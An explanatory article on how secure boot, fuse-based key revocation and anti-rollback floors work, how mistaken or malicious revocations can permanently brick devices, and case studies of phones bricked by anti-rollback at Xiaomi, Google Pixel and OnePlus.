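# Malicious or mistaken key revocation as a way to disable hardware fleets

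## Why chips carry keys and version limits that cannot be undone

Revoking a cryptographic key means marking it as no longer trusted. On many chips, this burns an eFuse, a physical bit that can change only once, and the chip then refuses any firmware signed with that key. Manufacturers build chips this way to lock out thieves who have stolen a key, and they use the same kind of fuse to block old firmware with known flaws. But if a manufacturer mistakenly revokes a key that is still in use, or an intruder does so deliberately, the device may be unable to start, and nobody can restore the fuse. Devices in a fleet trust the same keys and receive the same updates, so one bad change can reach all of them.

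A phone makes a good example, since it contains most of this machinery and its owner rarely has any reason to notice it.

### How a phone decides what it may run

When a phone turns on, its main chip runs firmware, the low-level software that sets up the hardware and then loads the operating system. The firmware is stored in flash memory, which can be rewritten. This lets the manufacturer fix bugs, but it also lets an intruder who has taken over the phone replace the firmware. With secure boot, the chip checks the firmware before running it.

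The check relies on digital signatures. The manufacturer holds a private signing key and gives out the matching public key. To sign firmware, it computes a hash (a short, fixed-length number that changes if even one bit of the input changes) and combines the hash with the signing key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the firmware, but only a holder of the signing key can make a new signature. The organisation that controls the signing key, called the signer, therefore decides what the phone will run.

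The phone can't rely on a public key stored in flash, because an intruder who replaced the firmware would replace the key as well. The chain has to start from two things that nobody can rewrite. One is the code that performs the first check, which engineers call the boot ROM. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, which describes the small control processors inside Nvidia's GPUs, states that this code must be immutable and hardwired into read-only memory, and calls that the industry norm. The other is a hash of the public key, which is stored in fuses.

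With those two in place, secure boot runs as follows:

1. The phone powers on and the chip executes the boot ROM. Some chips leave secure boot optional. On the small microcontrollers that Espressif's *Secure Boot v2* covers, the ROM first reads a fuse that records whether the manufacturer has switched it on.
2. The boot ROM reads the firmware from flash, along with the public key packed next to it. It hashes that key and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If the two differ, it stops.
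3. The boot ROM uses the key, which it now has grounds to trust, to check the signature on the firmware.
4. If the signature is good, the boot ROM hands over to the firmware, which checks the next piece of software before running it.

Chips store a hash in fuses, instead of the key itself, because fuses take up space. For example, CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware project, maintains Caliptra, an open design for a block of security circuitry that manufacturers build into data-centre chips. Caliptra supports one type of public key that takes up 2,592 bytes, but its fuses store only a 48-byte hash, which is used to verify the manufacturer's whole list of keys (CHIPS Alliance, 2025).

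Step 4 repeats until the operating system is running. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot*, the checks on an Android phone cover all the executable code and data in the version of Android that is starting. The phone hashes small parts whole and verifies large ones piece by piece as it reads them. If a check fails during startup, the phone does not start and its owner has to recover it.

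### Why a valid signature is not enough

Suppose the phone's manufacturer ships firmware version 5, discovers a serious flaw in it, and ships a repaired version 6. Version 5's signature is still valid, because it proves who approved the image and doesn't change when someone later finds a flaw. An attacker can therefore reinstall the genuine version 5 and exploit the flaw without forging anything.

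A downgrade attack can turn temporary control of a phone into permanent control, as the Android Open Source Project describes. The attacker may start with an exploit that disappears when the phone restarts. They use it to manually install an older version of Android and reboot into it. All the software involved in that reboot is properly signed, but the older version has a flaw that lets the attacker install an exploit that survives restarts. The attacker then controls the phone permanently and can turn off updates so that no fix arrives.

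A rollback floor, the lowest firmware security version that a device will run, closes this gap. The check that enforces it is called anti-rollback. Each release's signature covers its security version number, so an attacker cannot change the number without invalidating the signature. If *v* is the number in the firmware and *f* is the floor stored in the device, the device runs the firmware only if *v* ≥ *f*. *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, the Android Open Source Project's reference code for these checks, keeps several such numbers and requires the inequality to hold for each, so that separately updated parts of the system can have their own floors. Caliptra applies the same test and, according to CHIPS Alliance, refuses firmware below the floor "regardless of whether the signature is valid".

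The security version is separate from the ordinary release number, and a manufacturer need not raise the minimum security version with each release. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes a device that runs version 10 with a minimum of 7. The device can still return to versions 7 to 9 if version 10 has problems, and whoever deploys the firmware decides when to block those older versions.

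That freedom applies fully to the additional components that a chipmaker may list in an optional signed manifest, where each entry lists its version and its requested floor separately. It doesn't extend to Caliptra's own firmware, for which the same specification ties the floor to the image's version. Once the boot ROM has authenticated a release with a higher security version, it has the fuses burned to match, so the only way to avoid raising the floor is to keep the release's security version unchanged.

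Many devices keep a second copy of their firmware in case an update fails, and raising the minimum allowed version too early would make that copy unusable. The Android Open Source Project therefore recommends raising the minimum only after the new version is known to work, and Espressif's *Rollback and Anti-Rollback* describes the same order for the company's microcontrollers.

### What a stolen key requires

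A rollback floor does not protect against someone who has stolen the signing key. The thief can write malicious firmware, label it version 99, and sign it. The firmware passes the hash comparison, the signature check and the version check, so the chip accepts it as the manufacturer's.

The remedy is to stop accepting that key. The phone will keep working only if its chip accepted more than one key from the start, so that the signer can retire one and continue with another. Caliptra provides for four manufacturer keys of the common elliptic-curve type, and CHIPS Alliance lists a four-bit revocation mask in the fuses, with one bit per key. Once a bit is burned, the boot ROM rejects the corresponding key before it checks the signature.

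Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a small computer for robots and other embedded machines, has room for sixteen keys. According to Nvidia's *Secure Boot* guide, all but the last can be revoked. The fuses hold one hash computed over all sixteen, so a manufacturer that wants spare keys has to generate them before it burns that hash. Revocation can only remove keys, and a manufacturer that has used up its spares, or never made any, cannot add a new one to a machine that has already left the factory.

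Revoking a key is also less selective than setting a minimum firmware version. If the same key signed both good and bad firmware, revoking it blocks both, so the signer must first install a copy of the good firmware, signed with a key that will remain valid, on each phone.

Both checks are part of the boot sequence given earlier. In Caliptra, firmware must pass every check the boot ROM makes. The ROM first compares the manufacturer's list of keys with the hash in the fuses, then confirms that the key in use has not been revoked, verifies the firmware's signature and contents, and finally compares its security version with the floor.

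### Why the record goes into fuses

A rollback floor or revocation mark protects the phone only if an attacker can't rewrite the memory that holds it. If the phone kept its rollback floor in ordinary flash, next to the firmware, an attacker who wanted version 5 back could first change the floor from 6 to 5. He could also erase a revocation mark stored in flash, and the stolen key would work again.

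Some devices use a weaker arrangement. Nordic Semiconductor's *Downgrade protection* guide, for a line of wireless chips, describes a software method that keeps the current version number inside the active firmware image and a hardware method that keeps it in storage outside any image. The software method rejects outdated firmware that arrives as an ordinary update, but it would not stop someone who can overwrite the image directly, because doing so also overwrites the version number.

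Fuses solve this problem physically. A fuse bit leaves the factory as 0, and burning it permanently changes it to 1. Open Se Cura's *OTP Controller Technical Specification*, from an open-source chip project, distinguishes fuses from flash on this basis. NVIDIA gives the example of a fuse field that holds 1, which can later become 3 or 5 but never 4, because 4 is 100 in binary and the last bit cannot return to 0.

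For this reason a rollback floor in fuses cannot use ordinary binary counting, where going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean clearing two bits. Chips instead use something like tally marks, burning one more bit for each step, so 3 is 0111 and 4 is 1111. CHIPS Alliance requires this kind of encoding and recommends storing each bit three times, since a fuse is much more likely to fail by staying at 0 than by turning to 1 on its own. A power cut halfway through a burn does no harm, because the floor cannot have dropped and the chip finishes the burn at the next start. However, a 32-bit field can count only to 32, after which the floor can never rise again. Caliptra's counters must reach at least 64, and its designers expect manufacturers to use them sparingly.

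In Caliptra, only code in read-only memory can burn the fuses that raise the minimum firmware version. It does so before any replaceable firmware has control, and only on instructions inside an authenticated image. An intruder who has taken over the running system therefore cannot raise the minimum. The signer can raise it by issuing a release, so the fuses do not protect a device from whoever signs its firmware.

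A device can also store its minimum software version outside fuses. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity* rules, which phones must meet to count as compatible with Android, require rollback protection, but the storage only has to be tamper-evident, meaning the phone can detect interference from the operating system. When the owner unlocks the phone to install other software, the phone requires someone to confirm the change in person, erases the user's data, and resets the stored versions to zero. A minimum version stored in fuses cannot be reset this way. In Caliptra, it remains even after the chip is formally transferred to a new owner.

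### What the defender gives up

Once a fuse is blown, neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can restore it. According to CHIPS Alliance, if a release raises the rollback floor by mistake, nothing can lower it again, and the remedy is a new release whose version is at or above the mistaken value. Caliptra prevents the most basic error by rejecting a component manifest that requests a floor above its own version. It cannot detect a correctly signed and numbered release that raises the floor and later turns out to have a fault that makes users want the previous version back.

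The design has a further fuse that works somewhat like an undo by switching off the anti-rollback check. Burning this fuse is also irreversible, so it would permanently remove the chip's downgrade protection. The specification says that manufacturers must never set it on production devices.

A brick, meaning a device that cannot start, is recoverable if some signed firmware could revive it, even if the signer has yet to produce that firmware. For example, if a phone's minimum accepted version is one step above any release so far, its manufacturer can build and sign a release with the higher number, although someone must still get it onto a phone that does not start. A brick is permanent if no signed firmware can revive it, for example because someone has revoked every key that the chip accepts. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US standards institute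 NIST, makes a similar distinction between firmware attacks that can leave a system permanently inoperable and those that can leave it needing reprogramming by its original manufacturer.

"Recoverable" here means recoverable by the signer. The phone's owner has no signing key, so even a "recoverable" phone stays dead if the manufacturer has closed down, has lost the last key the chip accepts, or chooses not to support a six-year-old model.

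Some revocations change rewritable memory instead of burning a fuse. PCs use UEFI, the standard firmware that starts the operating system, which keeps two lists in rewritable memory: the keys and programs it accepts (db) and those it forbids (dbx). The Jetson computers use both fuses and UEFI lists. According to NVIDIA, the chain of trust that starts in the fuses ends at the bootloader, and UEFI then checks what follows against its lists, which the manufacturer can change with a signed update.

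A revocation list can block a single bad program, but a fuse mask can only revoke a key, which blocks everything that key ever signed. A wrong entry in the list can stop a PC from starting, just as a burned fuse can, but the entry is data, so someone with the right authority can replace it. This also makes the protection weaker, because it depends on the firmware accepting only authorised changes to the list. An attacker who finds a way to write directly to the memory where the list is stored could restore an older version.

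## How a revocation or a raised floor stops a device from starting

The separate checks of secure boot combine into one rule. Let *K* be the set of keys that a chip's fuses accept, *R* the keys in that set that someone has revoked, and *F* the rollback floor. Let *A* be the set of firmware images that can reach the chip, which includes whatever is in its boot slots and anything that someone can still install by update or by cable. The device starts only if *A* contains at least one image *a* that meets both conditions:

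key(*a*) ∈ *K* \ *R*  and  version(*a*) ≥ *F*

Here key(*a*) is the key that signed the image, and *K* \ *R* means the keys in *K* that are not in *R*.

Burning fuses can add keys to *R* or raise *F*, but neither change makes the chip accept an image it previously rejected. *K* is normally complete when the device leaves the factory, so almost every repair means adding an image to *A*. The signer can make a suitable image if it still holds a private key from *K* \ *R* and can give the image a version number of at least *F*. Somebody then has to load it onto the device.

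Meeting the rule doesn't guarantee a working device, because an image can pass both tests and still crash. Most devices also load several pieces of firmware in turn, each with its own version number. Every piece has to meet the rule, so a single outdated one is enough to stop the device from starting.

### A chip with four keys

An example chip accepts four keys, k0 to k3, and has a four-bit revocation mask and an eight-bit counter for the floor. NXP's i.MX processors use this kind of mask, and *Revoke Secure Boot Keys on i.MX* lists the binary masks for the four keys as 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000. The floor is the number of bits burned in the counter. Boot slot A holds version 4 and boot slot B holds version 3, both signed with k0. Each row below adds to the changes in the rows above it.

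| Change | Revocation mask | Counter (floor) | Result | Image that would revive the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0000 | 00000111 (3) | Both slots work | None needed |
| Floor rises to 4 | 0000 | 00001111 (4) | Only slot A works | None needed yet |
| Signer revokes k0 | 0001 | 00001111 (4) | Neither slot works | Version 4 or higher, signed with k1, k2 or k3 |
| Floor rises to 8 | 0001 | 11111111 (8) | Neither slot works | Version 8 or higher, signed with k1, k2 or k3 |
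| Signer revokes k1, k2 and k3 | 1111 | 11111111 (8) | Neither slot works | None exists |

Raising the floor from 4 to 8 makes little difference to the signer, who chooses the version number and can write 8 instead of 4. Once the last key is revoked, changing the version number doesn't help, because the device rejects every signature regardless of the floor.

### When no accepted key is left

AMD's Versal chips have three slots for a primary key. The signer can revoke two of them, but AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) warns that after one more revocation "the device is no longer bootable". The chips also have 256 revocation bits for secondary keys, and routine key changes can use these instead of the primary slots.

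NXP's processors use one of two secure boot systems, HABv4 or AHAB. HABv4 lets the signer revoke only the first three of four keys, so the fourth always remains. AHAB lets the signer revoke all four, and *Revoke Secure Boot Keys on i.MX* warns that a board with no available key cannot boot.

Nobody, including the signer and the chipmaker, can repair a device in this state, so the owner has to replace the chip. Changing the setting that caused the revocation doesn't help either. On some Jetson computers, setting it back to zero does not restore the key, according to NVIDIA's *PKC Key Revocation*.

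Some chips can revoke keys without an instruction from the signer. Espressif's ESP32-S2 microcontroller has an optional "aggressive" mode in which the boot ROM revokes a key as soon as a signature check with that key fails. The ROM first compares the image with a hash stored beside the signature and revokes nothing if they don't match, so ordinary memory corruption should usually do no lasting harm. If the hash matches but the signature is wrong, the ROM revokes the key it used for the check. Espressif warns that the device is permanently bricked if this happens with every key.

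A device may also have fewer spare keys than its chip allows. Espressif's software revokes unused key slots by default so that an attacker cannot fill them later. One developer wanted to change the signing key on an ESP32-S3 board, found that both spare slots were already revoked, and asked for help in *ESP32-S3 secure boot 2 after develoment (new signing key), revoke fuse burnt?*. Revoking the only remaining key would brick such a board. If the manufacturer instead lost the private half of that key, the board would keep running its current firmware but could never accept a new release.

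If spare keys do remain, revoking the key that signed the stored firmware still stops the device, but the signer can repair it with an image signed by a spare. Espressif's "conservative" procedure avoids the interruption:

1. The device installs an application signed with the new key in an unused part of its memory.
2. It restarts into that application.
3. The application checks that the bootloader, the program that starts it, also has a valid signature from the new key.
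4. Only then does the application burn the fuse that revokes the old key.

The third step matters because these devices cannot replace their bootloader over the air. If the factory signed the bootloader with the old key alone, revoking that key would leave the chip without a bootloader it could accept, and the current application would not run even though it was valid. Espressif therefore advises manufacturers to sign the bootloader, before installing it, with every key the device will need during its life.

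### How NVIDIA's DRIVE computers raise the floor

NVIDIA's DRIVE computers for vehicles use a more elaborate version of the eight-bit counter. NVIDIA calls its anti-rollback scheme ratcheting. According to NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, the floor for the company's own firmware is the sum of two numbers:

*F* = *N* + *t*

For the main early-boot firmware, *N* is a value from 0 to 127 that NVIDIA burns into seven fuses on its production line. Software cannot change it. The other value, *t*, is the number of burned bits in a separate 32-bit field, and the computer can burn more of those bits after it leaves the factory. If *N* is 2 and the computer has burned three bits, the floor is 5 and version 4 will not run.

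The factory sets no part of the floor for the customer's own software. Only one piece of that software, a configuration file called MB1-BCT, has a dedicated fuse counter, and this file lists the floors for all the other pieces. NVIDIA uses the same arrangement on its Jetson Orin computers. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* attributes it to a shortage of fuses and to customers' ability to change which components they use.

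A single counter can also cover more than one program. On DRIVE, the early-boot firmware and the firmware for a sleep state share a counter, so a manufacturer that raises the version of one also has to raise the version of the other, or the new floor will block the one left behind.

Raising the floor on a DRIVE computer works as follows:

1. During startup, the early firmware passes its version number to the bootloader.
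2. The bootloader compares this number with the fuses. If the number is higher, the bootloader sets the new floor to the lower of the versions in the two boot slots.
3. It checks an opt-in fuse, which the customer burns to allow these changes. Only software enforces this condition.
4. It checks two voltages, VDD (the chip's main supply) and VQPS (the supply for burning fuses), and the chip's temperature. If any of them is unsuitable, the computer continues to start without burning anything and tries again next time.
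5. It burns the new bits and gives the operating system a status such as "updated" or "failed".
6. If the customer has also burned the security-mode fuse, the bootloader locks fuse burning before the operating system takes over. NVIDIA's stated purpose is to prevent "malicious over-ratcheting", where an intruder raises the floor on purpose.

NVIDIA's *External Factors for Fuse Burning* shows that DriveOS 7.0.3, a newer version of the vehicle software, keeps the voltage and temperature checks. Postponing a burn weakens security, because the computer continues to accept firmware that the signer wanted to bar. But the computer still starts, and an operator who reads the status can see that the floor is unchanged.

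### When the floor is above the stored firmware

NVIDIA demonstrates this failure on a Jetson. An engineer installs version 3 of the UEFI firmware and a configuration file that sets the firmware's version floor to 3, then writes version 1 into both boot slots without changing the configuration file. At the next start, the boot software reports a version mismatch (expected 3, found 1) and stops. Falling back to the second slot can't help because it also holds version 1.

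The owner can repair this device if a signed image with version 3 or higher exists and the device has a working way to install it. If no such image exists, the signer has to issue one first.

What a device does after a failed check depends on its software. According to *Ratcheting*, a DRIVE computer enters recovery mode if the check fails in the boot ROM, and a failure one stage later can make it try the other boot slot. NVIDIA says that in DriveOS 7.0.3, failures in the earliest stages trigger a reset and later failures abort the startup. A reset alone won't repair anything, because it doesn't change the fuses or the stored firmware.

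Raising the floor can leave a device without a working fallback if its two slots hold different versions. Suppose slot A has version 6, slot B has version 5, and the device raises its floor to 6. It continues to run from slot A, and the owner may notice nothing for months. If slot A then fails, the device can't start from slot B because version 5 is below the floor. This mismatch has affected Google's Pixel phones. While slot A still works, an ordinary update can fix the problem by putting version 6 into slot B. Once slot A has failed, someone has to install an image from outside the device. DRIVE avoids this by setting the floor to the lower of the two versions, so it would stay at 5 until both slots had version 6.

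A raised floor can leave a device unusable if the new firmware proves faulty. Suppose version 6 passes its tests and raises the floor to 6, then begins to crash a month later. Version 5 worked, but the chip will no longer boot it. Version 6 still satisfies the boot rule, but the device is useless.

Only the signer can repair this, and the quickest way may be to relabel the version 5 code as security version 6 or 7 and sign it again. On Jetson computers, a manufacturer can set the version in a header when it builds the image, so the code need not change. The relabelled image restores the working software but also the flaw that led the signer to raise the floor, so it is a stopgap until a proper fix is ready. If version 6 runs long enough to download an update, the signer can deliver the replacement remotely. Otherwise, someone has to install it by hand.

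### When the counter runs out

A counter that uses one fuse bit per increase can be raised only a limited number of times. On Jetson Orin, the counter for the configuration file has four 32-bit fuse fields, which allow 128 increases. On DRIVE, the counter for NVIDIA's own early-boot firmware can be raised 32 times after the computer leaves the factory. At four increases a year, the Jetson Orin counter would last 32 years and the DRIVE counter eight.

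One mistake can use up a counter much sooner. NVIDIA says that versions typically rise by one at a time, but Jetson's boot software burns enough bits to match the new version, however large the jump. Someone who typed 128 instead of 12 could therefore use up the whole counter, if the release was properly signed and both boot slots held it. An attacker who controlled the signing key could do the same deliberately.

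Even if the floor is at the highest value the counter can record, the signer can still revive the device with an image numbered at that value, unless the image format cannot hold a number that high. In that case, the device would be permanently bricked.

The device then works, but the floor can no longer protect it against newly discovered flaws. Suppose the signer finds a flaw in a release numbered *M* and issues a repaired one. The repaired release must also be numbered *M* or higher, but the fuses cannot record a floor above *M*. Both releases satisfy version(*a*) ≥ *M*, so an attacker can reinstall the flawed one. The floor still blocks only releases numbered below *M*.

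The signer's one substitute is to sign the repaired release with a spare key and revoke the key that signed the flawed release. In the four-key example, after losing k0, the signer could do this twice before only one key was left.

### When a fuse burn stops halfway

According to All About Circuits, burning a fuse sends a current through a conductor and moves some of its material, which permanently raises the conductor's resistance. To burn fuses in its AM263 microcontrollers, Texas Instruments (2022) specifies a 1.7-volt supply that can provide a peak current of 100 milliamps. In the datasheet for its IWRL6432 chip, Texas Instruments (2022) warns that the wrong operating conditions or programming sequence can leave the device inoperable, and disclaims liability if this happens.

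The effect of interrupting a fuse burn depends on what the fuses hold. An interruption does not harm a rollback counter such as Caliptra's, and Microchip's *eFuse Programming Sequence* tells engineers to burn such values one bit at a time. On a DRIVE computer, the intended floor is no higher than the version in either slot, so both slots still pass and no repair is needed.

A half-burned key hash is far more serious, because the value in the fuses no longer matches any key the signer holds. If secure boot is already on and the chip has no other valid hash, *K* is effectively empty. In *TDA4VM*, a thread on Texas Instruments' support forum, a customer asked what would happen if a processor lost power while burning its keys. The reply was that it depends, but a chip with wrongly programmed keys would mostly be unusable.

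The manufacturer may be able to rescue the chip by burning the rest of the same hash, since every bit burned so far belongs to it. *Method apparatus for resuming and recovery checking from interrupted programming* (Kost, Lambert and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that can resume this way when someone restarts the process on the same range of memory. The rescue only works if the manufacturer still has the original hash and the chip can still run the code that burns fuses.

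A fuse can burn too weakly. According to NXP's *Fuse Usage on i.MX Devices* (2026), the most common failure is a burned 1 that reads as 0. This error can stop the device from starting if it occurs in a key hash, but in a revocation mask it makes a revoked key valid again. The document also describes a precaution that uses two copies.

Error-correcting codes also protect fuses, but they are unsuitable for values that change over time. The code's extra bits are calculated from the original value and stored in fuses too, so the chip cannot rewrite them when the value changes. NXP lets manufacturers program a word protected this way only once. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* forbids such codes on Caliptra's version counters and revocation masks, since the integrity check would probably fail after two burns. A manufacturer that ignored this rule could ship devices that handled their first revocation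 correctly and failed at the second.

### When no new image can reach the device

Most of the repairs above work only if they can be delivered to the device. A device that cannot start has no running software to receive an update over the network, so the repair usually has to be made over a cable, using a recovery mode built into the chip.

Manufacturers have a security reason to close that route. For the ESP32-S2, Espressif describes permanently disabling serial download mode as the most secure choice for production devices. In *Disable recovery mode*, a Jetson user, tanlu, worried that recovery mode lets anyone with physical access install new firmware, and found a fuse bit in NVIDIA's documentation that disables it. Once someone has burned that fuse, a device whose floor is above both stored versions is much harder to repair, even if the signer has a suitable image ready.

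A technician may still be able to recover a device bricked this way by opening it and writing directly to its flash chip, if the flash is a separate part and the technician has the right equipment. The owner has to pay for this work on each device. At twenty minutes per device, a fleet of ten thousand would take more than 3,300 hours.

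## Phones disabled by anti-rollback

Phone makers sometimes raise the rollback floor on phones already sold, through the same updates that add new features. Most owners never notice, but some who later installed older software, or whose phones tried to fall back to it, were left with a phone that would not start.

### Xiaomi, July 2018

In July 2018, Xiaomi released a test version of its Android software, MIUI 10 Global Beta 8.7.5, for eight models. On one of them, the Redmi Note 5 Pro, the update also switched on anti-rollback. According to XDA Developers' *Xiaomi's Anti-Rollback Protection Explained*, Xiaomi had not told users beforehand. Some disliked the beta, tried to return to the stable MIUI 9, and bricked their phones.

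Phones rejected the older version when owners tried to install it with Xiaomi's own tool or fastboot, Android's standard tool for installing software over a cable. TWRP, a popular unofficial recovery program, installed it without comparing version numbers, and XDA Developers attributes nearly all the bricks to it. Unlocking the phone did not help because Xiaomi's anti-rollback check stayed on, whereas Google's standard version turns off on unlocked phones. PiunikaWeb (2019) also reported bricks on unlocked phones.

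These phones could be recovered only with Xiaomi's permission. Their Qualcomm chips have an emergency mode that can load new firmware onto a dead phone, but Xiaomi had restricted it to authorised accounts. An owner could visit a service centre or pay someone who had such an account. In a forum statement quoted by Gadgets 360, Xiaomi warned users not to downgrade and directed those with bricked phones to a service centre. The statement gives the build as 8.7.6, not 8.7.5.

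Xiaomi said anti-rollback was meant to keep phones stable and secure. According to XDA Developers, Xiaomi also had a commercial reason, because resellers were buying Chinese models in bulk, installing altered software, sometimes with malware, and selling them abroad as official global phones. Anti-rollback stopped the resellers from exploiting flaws in older versions of MIUI.

### The Pixel 6 and Android 13, August 2022

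A Google Pixel 6 could brick itself even if its owner never chose to downgrade. The old bootloader on the Pixel 6, 6 Pro and 6a had a security flaw, so Google included a repaired one in Android 13 and raised the minimum bootloader version the phones would accept, which blocked the old one. GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android, said the higher minimum kept attackers from bypassing fixes to verified boot and to the trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the system that handles sensitive data.

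The trouble came from the second boot slot. A Pixel installs each ordinary update in the slot it is not using, then restarts into that slot. The failure could unfold as follows:

1. The phone runs Android 12 from slot A and installs Android 13, with the new bootloader, in slot B.
2. It starts successfully from slot B and raises the floor. Slot A still holds Android 12 and the old bootloader.
3. The owner, typically a developer, installs another build in slot B, and that build fails to start.
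4. The phone falls back to slot A, as it should after a failed update.
5. The bootloader in slot A is below the floor, so the phone refuses it and does not start.

Android Police described one developer who lost a Pixel 6 this way while working on a build of Android 13 made from the public source code. The slot that failed probably still held a bootloader new enough to pass the anti-rollback check, but the phone was no longer set to start from that slot. Android Police knew of no way to switch it back.

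Accounts differ on whether ordinary owners were at risk. Android Police thought a freak crash could in principle trigger the same failure on an unmodified phone, but called the odds "vanishingly small". Google told 9to5Google, a technology news site, much the same about locked phones. GrapheneOS said locked phones were safe because the update software had disabled the fallback before the floor rose. This account is the most convincing because it explains what protected them. In any case, the next monthly update would replace the old software in the unused slot and remove the mismatch.

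Google published instructions to help people who install software by hand put Android 13 in both slots. According to 9to5Google's *Google posts additional instructions for Pixel 6 owners that flashed Android 13*, the simplest method was to install the full update package again, which replaced Android 12 in the slot that still held it. Google also planned to add a prompt to its web-based installation tool.

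GrapheneOS changed its own installer and argued that Google should have prevented the problem in firmware. Before falling back to the other slot, the phone could have checked whether that slot's firmware was too old to run. GrapheneOS considered this check less safe than its new installation procedure, but the check would have stopped people from bricking phones with incomplete installations.

### Google's rebuilt Android 12

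The higher minimum version also caused a problem for people with working phones. App developers often need an older version of Android to test their software, and a Pixel 6 updated to Android 13 could no longer run any existing Android 12 release.

On 29 August 2022, Google released a remedy, which its *Developer Support images for Pixel* describes as modified versions of Android 12 and its later feature update, 12L. Google took stable public builds, added the repaired bootloader, and raised the anti-rollback number to match the new minimum. The phone could then run an old version of Android without the old bootloader.

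This is safer than giving old firmware a higher number, because the bootloader flaw stays fixed, but the rest of the software is still old. The Android 12 image has security fixes only up to February 2022, and the 12L image up to July 2022. Phones running them do not receive the usual over-the-air security updates. The images also have not gone through Google's full compatibility approval, so some apps may not work normally. Google says they are unsuitable for general use.

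An owner can move from one of these images to the latest public version of Android, but not to an original Android 12 release. Google offers the images only for the Pixel 6 and 6 Pro, although the 6a had the same restriction. They are also little help for a phone that can no longer start, because Google's web tool requires the owner to unlock the phone and change a setting in Android first.

### Later increases on Pixel phones

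Google raised the anti-rollback floor again in May 2025, on the Pixel 6, 6 Pro and 6a and the Pixel 8, 8 Pro and 8a. It warned that once updated, these phones could not return to a vulnerable earlier bootloader. CalyxOS, another independent Android project, told its users in *May 2025 Security update* (2025) that they could no longer install and start older Android 15 builds. The same restriction applied to Google's own Android and every other version for those phones, so users could not avoid it by switching to another supplier's software.

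Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* warns that after the May 2025 update, a phone's unused slot still holds an older bootloader, and the phone can become unbootable if a later manual installation fails. It gives the same warning for the May 2026 update, which raised the minimum bootloader version allowed on the Pixel 10, 10 Pro, 10 Pro XL and 10 Pro Fold. In both cases, Google tells people who install updates manually to boot the new version once, install the full update package again, and restart.

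Almost four years after the Pixel 6 failures, Google still relied on these users to follow extra instructions. 9to5Google's *Pixel 10's May 2026 update prevents you from installing older Android versions* (2026) noted that Google was raising the minimum allowed version more often and asked the company to give the public, or at least developers, tools to recover stuck phones.

### OnePlus, January 2026

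OnePlus sells phones with ColorOS in China and OxygenOS elsewhere. In January 2026, AdaUnlocked, a member of the XDA forums, warned that new ColorOS builds permanently raised the minimum firmware version the phones would accept. DroidWin, a site for people who modify their phones, published the claim, and larger outlets repeated it, so their early stories rested largely on one forum report.

Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) listed the builds that DroidWin considered affected:

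- ColorOS 16.0.3.500 on the Ace 5 and Ace 5 Pro
- ColorOS 16.0.3.501 on the OnePlus 13 and 13T
- ColorOS 16.0.3.503 on the OnePlus 15

According to these reports, installing the update burned a fuse. The phone would keep working but would brick if its owner later installed older official software or a custom ROM (an unofficial version of Android) built on older firmware. 9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software* quotes a forum warning that unofficial repair tools would also fail.

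DroidWin's *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!* says that OnePlus then removed its official downgrade packages for the OnePlus 12 and 13. DroidWin took this as a sign that even the company's approved method might brick a phone.

OnePlus told Android Authority in an email, published on 27 January, that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades to strengthen security and would restore them in its next routine update. Until then, customers who wanted to downgrade could contact its after-sales service. Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026) reports that OnePlus confirmed the statement also applied to OxygenOS, which DroidWin had first thought safe.

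In its statement, OnePlus did not mention fuses or bricked phones or say what threat the change addressed. Android Authority relayed a claim that thieves could use a flaw to wipe stolen phones and sell them as working ones, but OnePlus neither confirmed nor denied it. OnePlus also referred to builds numbered 16.0.2.50x, while the earlier reports referred to 16.0.3.500, .501 and .503. The company may have made a typing error.

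Firmware files offer some evidence independent of OnePlus and the original forum post. Each file contains an anti-rollback number, and installing a file numbered 1 raises the phone's minimum accepted number to 1. DroidWin's *How to Check Anti RollBack Index of OnePlus Device & Firmware* publishes automated scans by Bartixxx32, a developer on GitHub. The 2 February scans of global, European, Indian and Chinese firmware contradict part of the early coverage.

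| Model | Early reports | Number in the scanned firmware |
|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 12 | Not yet affected | 1 in all four regions |
| OnePlus 13 | Affected | 1 in all four regions |
| OnePlus 15 | Affected | 0 in all four regions |

The Chinese file for the OnePlus 15 was 16.0.3.503, the build that DroidWin had called dangerous. Either that early report was wrong about this model or the scan missed something. *Firmware archive ROM archive OTA resolver* at danielspringer.at, which stores OnePlus firmware and runs similar scans, warns that a file without an alert may still contain protection that its software can't detect.

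### Whether OnePlus downgrades came back

Even on phones that had burned the fuse, OnePlus could keep its promise by copying Google's approach and rebuilding older software with the number 1. On phones that never burned the fuse, which may include the OnePlus 15, it could offer the old packages again.

DroidWin reports that OnePlus gradually began releasing downgrade packages again through its Downgrade Assistant, letting owners move from OxygenOS 16 to an older version. DroidWin also added an Android 15 build, 15.0.0.862, to its list of firmware to avoid on the OnePlus 12, 13 and Ace 5. Ordinary Android 15 firmware from before the change should not raise the anti-rollback floor, so this build looks like an older system that OnePlus rebuilt with the higher number. But DroidWin doesn't explain the entry, and the listing alone doesn't prove this.

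OnePlus does not appear to have lowered the floor in later firmware. In *Oneplus 13 mit ARB = 1*, a thread on the forum of Android developer iodé, a user noted that OnePlus 13 build 16.0.7.201 still had an anti-rollback number of 1. The reply was that iodé's software was therefore safe to install, because it was built on firmware with the same number. In July 2026, Notebookcheck's *OnePlus tightens ColorOS bootloader unlock policy* still described downgrades as permanently blocked on affected phones.

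OnePlus most likely restored downgrades to selected packages, while the original firmware remained unusable on phones whose minimum allowed firmware version had risen. If so, "temporarily paused" accurately described OnePlus's downgrade service but wrongly suggested that the restriction on those phones was temporary too. An owner who read it as permission to reinstall an old file could have bricked a working phone.

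DroidWin also said only a new motherboard could revive a phone bricked this way. If the floor is the only obstacle, that overstates the damage, because signed firmware numbered 1 should revive the existing board if someone can load it. Android Authority advised owners of bricked phones to contact customer support. Mohammed noted in *OnePlus Confirms Anti-Rollback Bricking Issue Is Temporary* that OnePlus did not say whether repairs would be free.

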